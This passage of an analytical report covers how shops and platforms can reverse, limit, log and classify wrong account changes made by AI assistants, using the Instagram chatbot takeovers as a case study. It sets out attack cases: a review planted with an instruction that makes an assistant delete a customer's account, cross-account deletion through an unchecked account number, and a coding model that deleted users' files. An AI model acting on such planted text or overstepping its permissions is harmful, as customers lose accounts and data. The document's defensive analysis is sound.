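A recovery period meets the first condition if the shop keeps all of Carlos's data, including his orders and store credit. Because the deletion ran under Carlos's login, it meets the second only if that login can still restore the account without help from staff. If the deletion also cancelled an order and the warehouse has sold his jacket to somebody else, the third condition is not met.

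The developer has to prepare for reversal before the tool runs. In *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents that share a system, each tool has a "prepare" step that saves what a reversal will need. For `edit_email`, the shop needs to save the old address. It should also send notices to that address during the recovery period. Otherwise, a thief could change the address and then delete the account, and the deletion notice would go to the thief.

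Restoring too much can cause further damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring an entire file to its earlier version also erased changes that someone else had made since. If Alice has placed an order since the mistaken email change, the shop should restore only her email address.

Delays also inconvenience honest customers. A customer who wants her data deleted has to wait. If a new email address takes effect only after a waiting period, a customer who has lost access to her old mailbox may miss a password reset or a delivery notice. Few designs for AI agents offer reversal. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and some of these only restore an agent's own memory.

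### Rate limits and logs

OWASP notes that monitoring and rate limits only reduce the damage. If the shop allows at most *L* account deletions an hour and takes *T* hours to notice a problem, it loses at most *L* × *T* accounts. With a limit of ten and a six-hour delay, that is 60 accounts. But a planted review that causes 20 deletions over a month would never reach the limit. A limit per customer wouldn't help either, because each victim loses only one account. An attacker could also use up a strict hourly limit for the whole shop and prevent real customers from closing their accounts.

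Rate limits give stronger protection against someone guessing a recovery code. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so 100 different guesses have a one in 10,000 chance of success. But an attacker who can make 100 guesses against each of 10,000 accounts should expect to get into about one, so the shop also needs to watch for failed guesses across many accounts.

A log can help the shop detect such patterns and establish what happened afterwards. For changes to login methods, NIST requires services to record the date and time and recommends recording the source, such as the device or network address. An assistant's log needs more than that. For each account change, the shop should record:

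- the requester, the session and the target account
- the tool's arguments and the values they replaced
- the text that the model had read before it proposed the call
- the confirmation that the application displayed, and the response to it

With these records, the shop could see that Carlos had asked about a jacket and that the model had read a review containing a deletion instruction. It could then remove the review and look for other customers whose assistants had read it. The shop should restrict access to the log, since it contains customers' conversations and old addresses, and keep it where the assistant's credential can't be used to change it.

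### Harm that remains after a reversal

Suppose a thief uses a changed email address to get into Alice's account. The shop can restore her address, end the thief's session and cancel any unused reset links, but he still knows what he read in her messages, including what other people wrote to her. Waghmare and Sufi put the intended delivery of information to outsiders in their least reversible class, even if someone can later delete the stored message. *CoAgent* likewise treats sent emails and completed payments as impossible to reverse. A refund may return Alice's money, but it is a second payment that someone has to agree to make.

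## How such cases are documented

A shop's log can show what happened in one conversation, but outsiders can seldom read it. They have to rely on public records, which people usually make for some other purpose, such as training students or complying with a breach law.

### What each kind of record can establish

| Record | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
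| Teaching lab | PortSwigger's practice shop | the failure is possible | whether any real shop has the flaw |
| Security researcher's report | Zenity Labs on Salesforce's Einstein | the flaw existed in a product, in the researcher's set-up | whether attackers used it |
| Vulnerability entry | CVE-2025-12420 in ServiceNow | a specific flaw has an identifier and usually a fixed version | whether it harmed anyone |
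| Breach notice | Meta's letter to Nebraska | a company told the authorities that a breach had affected people | often, the technical cause |
| Incident database | an entry on the Instagram takeovers | somebody reported the event | whether the report is right |
| System card | OpenAI on GPT-5.6 | the behaviour occurred in the developer's tests or internal use | how often it occurs elsewhere |

PortSwigger built its practice shop to be vulnerable to the attack. The attacks that researchers report can also depend on the set-up. For example, Zenity's attack on Einstein worked only if a company had added an extra tool.

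Researchers often send their findings to a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays for reports of flaws. The company decides whether a report qualifies under the programme's rules, and a report can be ineligible even if the flaw is real. Anthropic ruled a report on its browser extension ineligible, but that decision alone didn't show that the attack had failed.

A vulnerability entry gives a flaw one name that everyone can use. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in a public vulnerability database, includes an entry for a flaw in 9router, a program that forwards requests to other providers using stored credentials. An outsider could reach 9router without logging in and might be able to use those credentials. The entry lists 0.5.2 as the fixed version. It also includes an assessment for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated July 10, 2026, that records "Exploitation: none",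 which means the assessors knew of no attacks by then, though some may have happened.

Neither Meta's letter nor the Maine form gives a vulnerability identifier for the Instagram flaw. These identifiers mostly help people who have to install a fix themselves, and Instagram's users had nothing to install. Anyone who searches only vulnerability entries would probably miss the case.

Companies file breach notices because the law requires them, so a notice may exist even when a company would rather say nothing, but it may contain very little information. On the form published by the Office of the Maine Attorney General, Meta described the breach only as "Other" and left the field for the information acquired blank. US state laws generally require a notice when outsiders may have obtained personal information. If instructions planted in a review cause a shop's assistant to delete a customer's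 account, and nobody reads the customer's data, the shop may have nothing to report. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also counts the accidental or unlawful destruction of personal data as a breach.

Developers decide which cases go into their system cards, and outsiders usually can't check those cases. Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent a case in which its own model deleted the wrong machines.

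### Filing one wrong call

Suppose Alice logs in to the shop and asks the assistant to delete account 1042, which is Bob's. The shop's deletion tool takes the account number as an argument and runs under a service account. It doesn't check whether Alice owns the account, so it deletes Bob's.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists types of software flaw. *CWE-639* covers the record-number flaw described earlier, where the key that the user can change is 1042. According to MITRE, the attacker will probably have logged in, as Alice has. In its example, a website lists a customer's own invoices but will display any invoice whose number the customer sends. Among other remedies, MITRE suggests keeping the key out of the user's control, as the session form does.

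MITRE's *CWE-862* ("missing authorization") covers products that perform no authorization check when someone tries to use a resource, which also describes the shop. MITRE places CWE-639 under "incorrect authorization" (CWE-863) instead, which suggests that a check exists but gives the wrong answer. Yet one of MITRE's examples of missing authorization is a message board that checks a user's password and then displays any private message whose number the user supplies. This is almost the same flaw as in the invoice example, so MITRE's examples don't clearly separate the two types.

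For the shop, MITRE's advice on choosing a type favours CWE-639, which is a "Base" type, a level of detail that MITRE prefers for describing root causes. CWE-862 is a broader "Class", and version 5.0 of MITRE's *CWE-862* still advises using it only after careful review. *Missing Authorization*, a page in a related MITRE catalogue of defences, includes the comment that CWE-862 "could apply to all resource accesses".

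MITRE's *CWE-441*, the type named after the confused deputy, is narrower than Hardy's story might suggest. It covers a product that forwards a request to a party outside its control without preserving the request's original source, so the request seems to come from the product. The shop's assistant fits this definition if the assistant counts as the product and the customer database as the outside party, but not if the product is the whole shop, because then the request never leaves it. Hardy's compiler fits only if the operating system counts as the outside party.

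In MITRE's example, a component on a chip fetches protected data for a program that isn't allowed to read it. The fix is to forward the program's identity with the request, much as the shop could present Alice's own token. But MITRE notes that "confused deputy" could arguably describe most flaws that need an active attacker. An engineer therefore can't learn much from the label about what to fix unless the record also specifies whose identity the software lost.

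OWASP published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Bob's case seems to belong under "Identity and Privilege Abuse", because Alice benefits from the assistant's access. It could also go under "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", which covers an agent that stays within its permissions but uses a legitimate tool unsafely. The assistant's service account had permission to delete Bob's account, so the category depends on whether the person filing the case looks at Alice's permissions or the assistant's.

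MITRE also runs ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Alice's request would fall under "AI Agent Tool Invocation", and a narrower technique covers destroying data through an agent's tools. These labels describe what an attacker does, so they don't identify the missing comparison in the shop's software.

Small changes to the case alter the labels:

| Classification | Alice asks for Bob's account | A review deletes Carlos's account in his session | The model uses Bob's number by mistake |
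|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-639 | fits best | doesn't fit, because the account is his | fits the flaw, though nobody meant to exploit it |
| CWE-862 | fits, but is broad | doesn't fit if a check ran and passed | fits, but is broad |
| CWE-441 | depends on what counts as the product | may fit, because the software loses track of the reviewer | depends on what counts as the product |
| OWASP's agentic list | Identity and Privilege Abuse, or Tool Misuse | Agent Goal Hijack | probably Tool Misuse |
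| MITRE ATLAS | AI Agent Tool Invocation | indirect prompt injection, then AI Agent Tool Invocation | no technique, because there is no attacker |

People who file real vulnerabilities often choose more than one type. The 9router flaw has four types, CWE-441 and three for authentication. Exploit Intel's *CWE-639*, a list compiled from vulnerability entries, includes flaws in the AI products Dify and Open WebUI, one of them in access to users' notes. GCVE files a flaw in the monitoring software Grafana under the same type because it let administrators delete pending invitations in an organization they didn't belong to. This is close to what happened to Bob, but no language model was involved. A search for CWE-639 will return ordinary web flaws alongside any wrong tool calls, and the type doesn't record whether a model supplied the key. A reader also can't simply count the entries, since GCVE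 lists 5,484 vulnerabilities under this type and Exploit Intel lists 1,777.

### Where the Instagram records disagree

The first press reports on the Instagram takeovers relied largely on videos and posts, and some of their claims conflict with what Meta later told the authorities.

The reports disagree most directly about two-factor authentication. Meta and the hackers cited by Krebs on Security indicated that it kept intruders out, but The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* claims that the intruders bypassed it "entirely". That article draws heavily on The CyberSec Guru's *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026), a blog post whose headline mentions the bypass.

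Some of this disagreement may be about wording. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) says that changing the email address let hackers "successfully complete two-factor authentication". Tangermann seems to mean the one-time code that the assistant sent to the new address. That code let hackers reset the password, but it wasn't a second proof required besides the password. IBTimes UK's *'The Chatbot Asked No Questions'* notes that reports differed on the point and doesn't resolve it.

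Meta is best placed to settle this, because it can compare each reset with the account's settings and later logins. It has an interest in the answer, but hackers showing off a method agreed with it, and they had little reason to understate what the method could do. The figure of 20,225 doesn't help settle the question if Meta left protected accounts out of it, as it did in Nebraska.

The start of the abuse is harder to establish. The Maine form gives April 17, while Engadget cites a report by the news site 404 Media that Telegram users had discussed the flaw since March. The Decoder, citing The CyberSec Guru, puts the first mention in late March. These dates are compatible if people discussed the method before anyone used it, or if the early messages were about a different trick. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives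 April 17 only as a possible date for the first unauthorized access.

Meta's logs should be the best evidence of when the first misdirected reset link was sent, but Meta doesn't explain in its filings how it chose April 17 as the date. The original Telegram messages would be better evidence of when the method began to circulate, but Engadget and The Decoder describe them only second-hand.

Meta says it discovered the vulnerability on May 31, but The Decoder reports that the company released an emergency fix on the evening of Friday, May 29. Both dates could be right only if Meta changed the tool before it understood what was wrong. Deadlines for notifying people often run from the date of discovery, so a company may prefer a later date. Meta's internal change records could show when it turned off the tool, but it hasn't published them.

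Statements by Meta's spokesman would be weaker evidence that the fix had stopped the attacks than a test by a researcher who tried the method on their own account after May 31. In an update based on a post on X, The CyberSec Guru claims that Meta hid the feature but left the software behind it reachable. This Week in Security wrote on June 6 that some people were reporting continued hacks.

Even a date on an official form has to be read with care. The Maine form gives June 19 as the day Meta notified consumers, but *this week in security* had reported on the filing almost two weeks earlier, so Meta must have entered a planned date or amended the form later.

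The meaning of the victim count changed from one record to the next. Maine's form has a field for the "total number of persons affected", which doesn't distinguish confirmed victims from possible ones. Help Net Security wrote that attackers had hijacked 20,225 accounts. The Decoder wrote in a single article that hackers had compromised "at least" that many and that Meta called the figure an upper bound, which can both be true only if the figure is exact. SecurityWeek more carefully described 20,225 people as "potentially affected" and explained that the true number could be smaller. Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*, a Swedish article from September or later, still calls the number of hijacked accounts unclear and doesn't mention the filing.

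Meta's letter to Nebraska is the best guide to the count because it gives the counting rule described earlier. If Meta applied this rule everywhere, the figure means that strangers entered at most 20,225 accounts.

### How incident databases build their entries

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1510*, the monitor automatically collects and classifies events from news sources. The AI Incident Database, a separate project, accepts submissions from the public and has human editors.

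The OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) consists mainly of a summary and an explanation of why the event counts as an incident. The OECD labels both as AI-generated and asks readers not to report them as its official views. According to the explanation, the cause was a malfunction in the chatbot's "security logic", while Meta attributes it to a separate code path. The entry dates from June 1, before Meta wrote its letter, and doesn't include the number of accounts affected or any detail about two-factor authentication.

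Incident 1510 covers the same takeovers and lists Daniel Atherton as its editor. He uses words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly" and warns that the incident date, May 31, is approximate. An August 2026 copy of the entry relied on two press reports, from 404 Media and the BBC, and left out the Maine form, which had been public since June and would have supplied an earlier date and a count. A human editor can express doubt more carefully than an automatic summary, but someone still has to update the entry when better evidence appears.

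The OECD's automatic labels can also cause searches to miss cases. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* lists the system's task as "Content generation", although the harm came from commands run by a coding agent. The Instagram entry is labeled "Interaction support/chatbots", so a researcher who looked for unintended actions under either label would miss the other case. The GPT-5.6 entry also attributes the deletions to misalignment in how the model interpreted instructions and permissions, which doesn't match OpenAI's explanation of the home directory error.

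Duplicates are another problem, because continued news coverage of the same event can increase the number of entries. The OECD's *Instagram AI Moderation Triggers Mass Account Bans and User Outcry* (2025) dates from June 16, 2025, and describes thousands of mistaken bans on Instagram. The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025) followed on August 15. The two entries probably concern the same wave of bans, though neither summary confirms it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1219* gathers several users' complaints about such bans into one entry. These cases involved moderation systems rather than chat assistants.

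The AI Incident Database tries to limit this by grouping "variants" (similar cases with the same causes, harms and AI system) under the first reported incident. That makes sense for counting distinct failures, but the Instagram entry counts as one whether hackers took four accounts or 20,000. The database also suggests similar incidents by comparing their text. For the Instagram case, it suggested a disinformation campaign, Microsoft's chatbot Tay and a hack of Apple's Face ID, none of which involved an assistant changing the wrong person's account.

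### Facts that a useful record needs

The following list is an inference from the four roles in a tool call and the disagreements above, not a published standard. A record of a wrong account change should give:

1. who wrote the instruction, and its exact words if they survive
2. whose session it was, or how the service identified a requester who couldn't log in
3. whose credential the tool presented, and what else it could reach
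4. which account the call changed, and how
5. which tool and argument values the model chose, and which checks ran
6. when the first wrong call happened, and when the company discovered and fixed the flaw
7. how many accounts the failure affected, and the rule for counting them

The first four items correspond to the four roles. The fifth helps an engineer locate the fault, and the last two would have prevented much of the confusion over Instagram. Applied to Meta's letter to Nebraska, the list gives this result:

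| Fact | What the letter contains | Adequate? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "unauthorized third parties" asked for reset links, but Meta doesn't quote a request | partly |
| Session or identification | the users were locked out, and the system didn't properly verify the email address | mostly |
| Credential | nothing | no |
| Account and change | reset links for other people's accounts, which let strangers set new passwords | yes |
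| Call and checks | the failed email comparison, but no tool name or arguments | partly |
| Dates | discovery on May 31 and the tool disabled on the day Meta identified the attacks, but no start date | partly |
| Count | 37 users in Nebraska, with the counting rule | yes, for Nebraska |

The Maine form supplies the start date and the national total, so a reader needs both documents. Neither document records the tool call. A single log line with the function's name, its arguments and the credential it used would show whether the system added a new address to the account, as the Telegram video suggests, and whether the model or other software chose that address.
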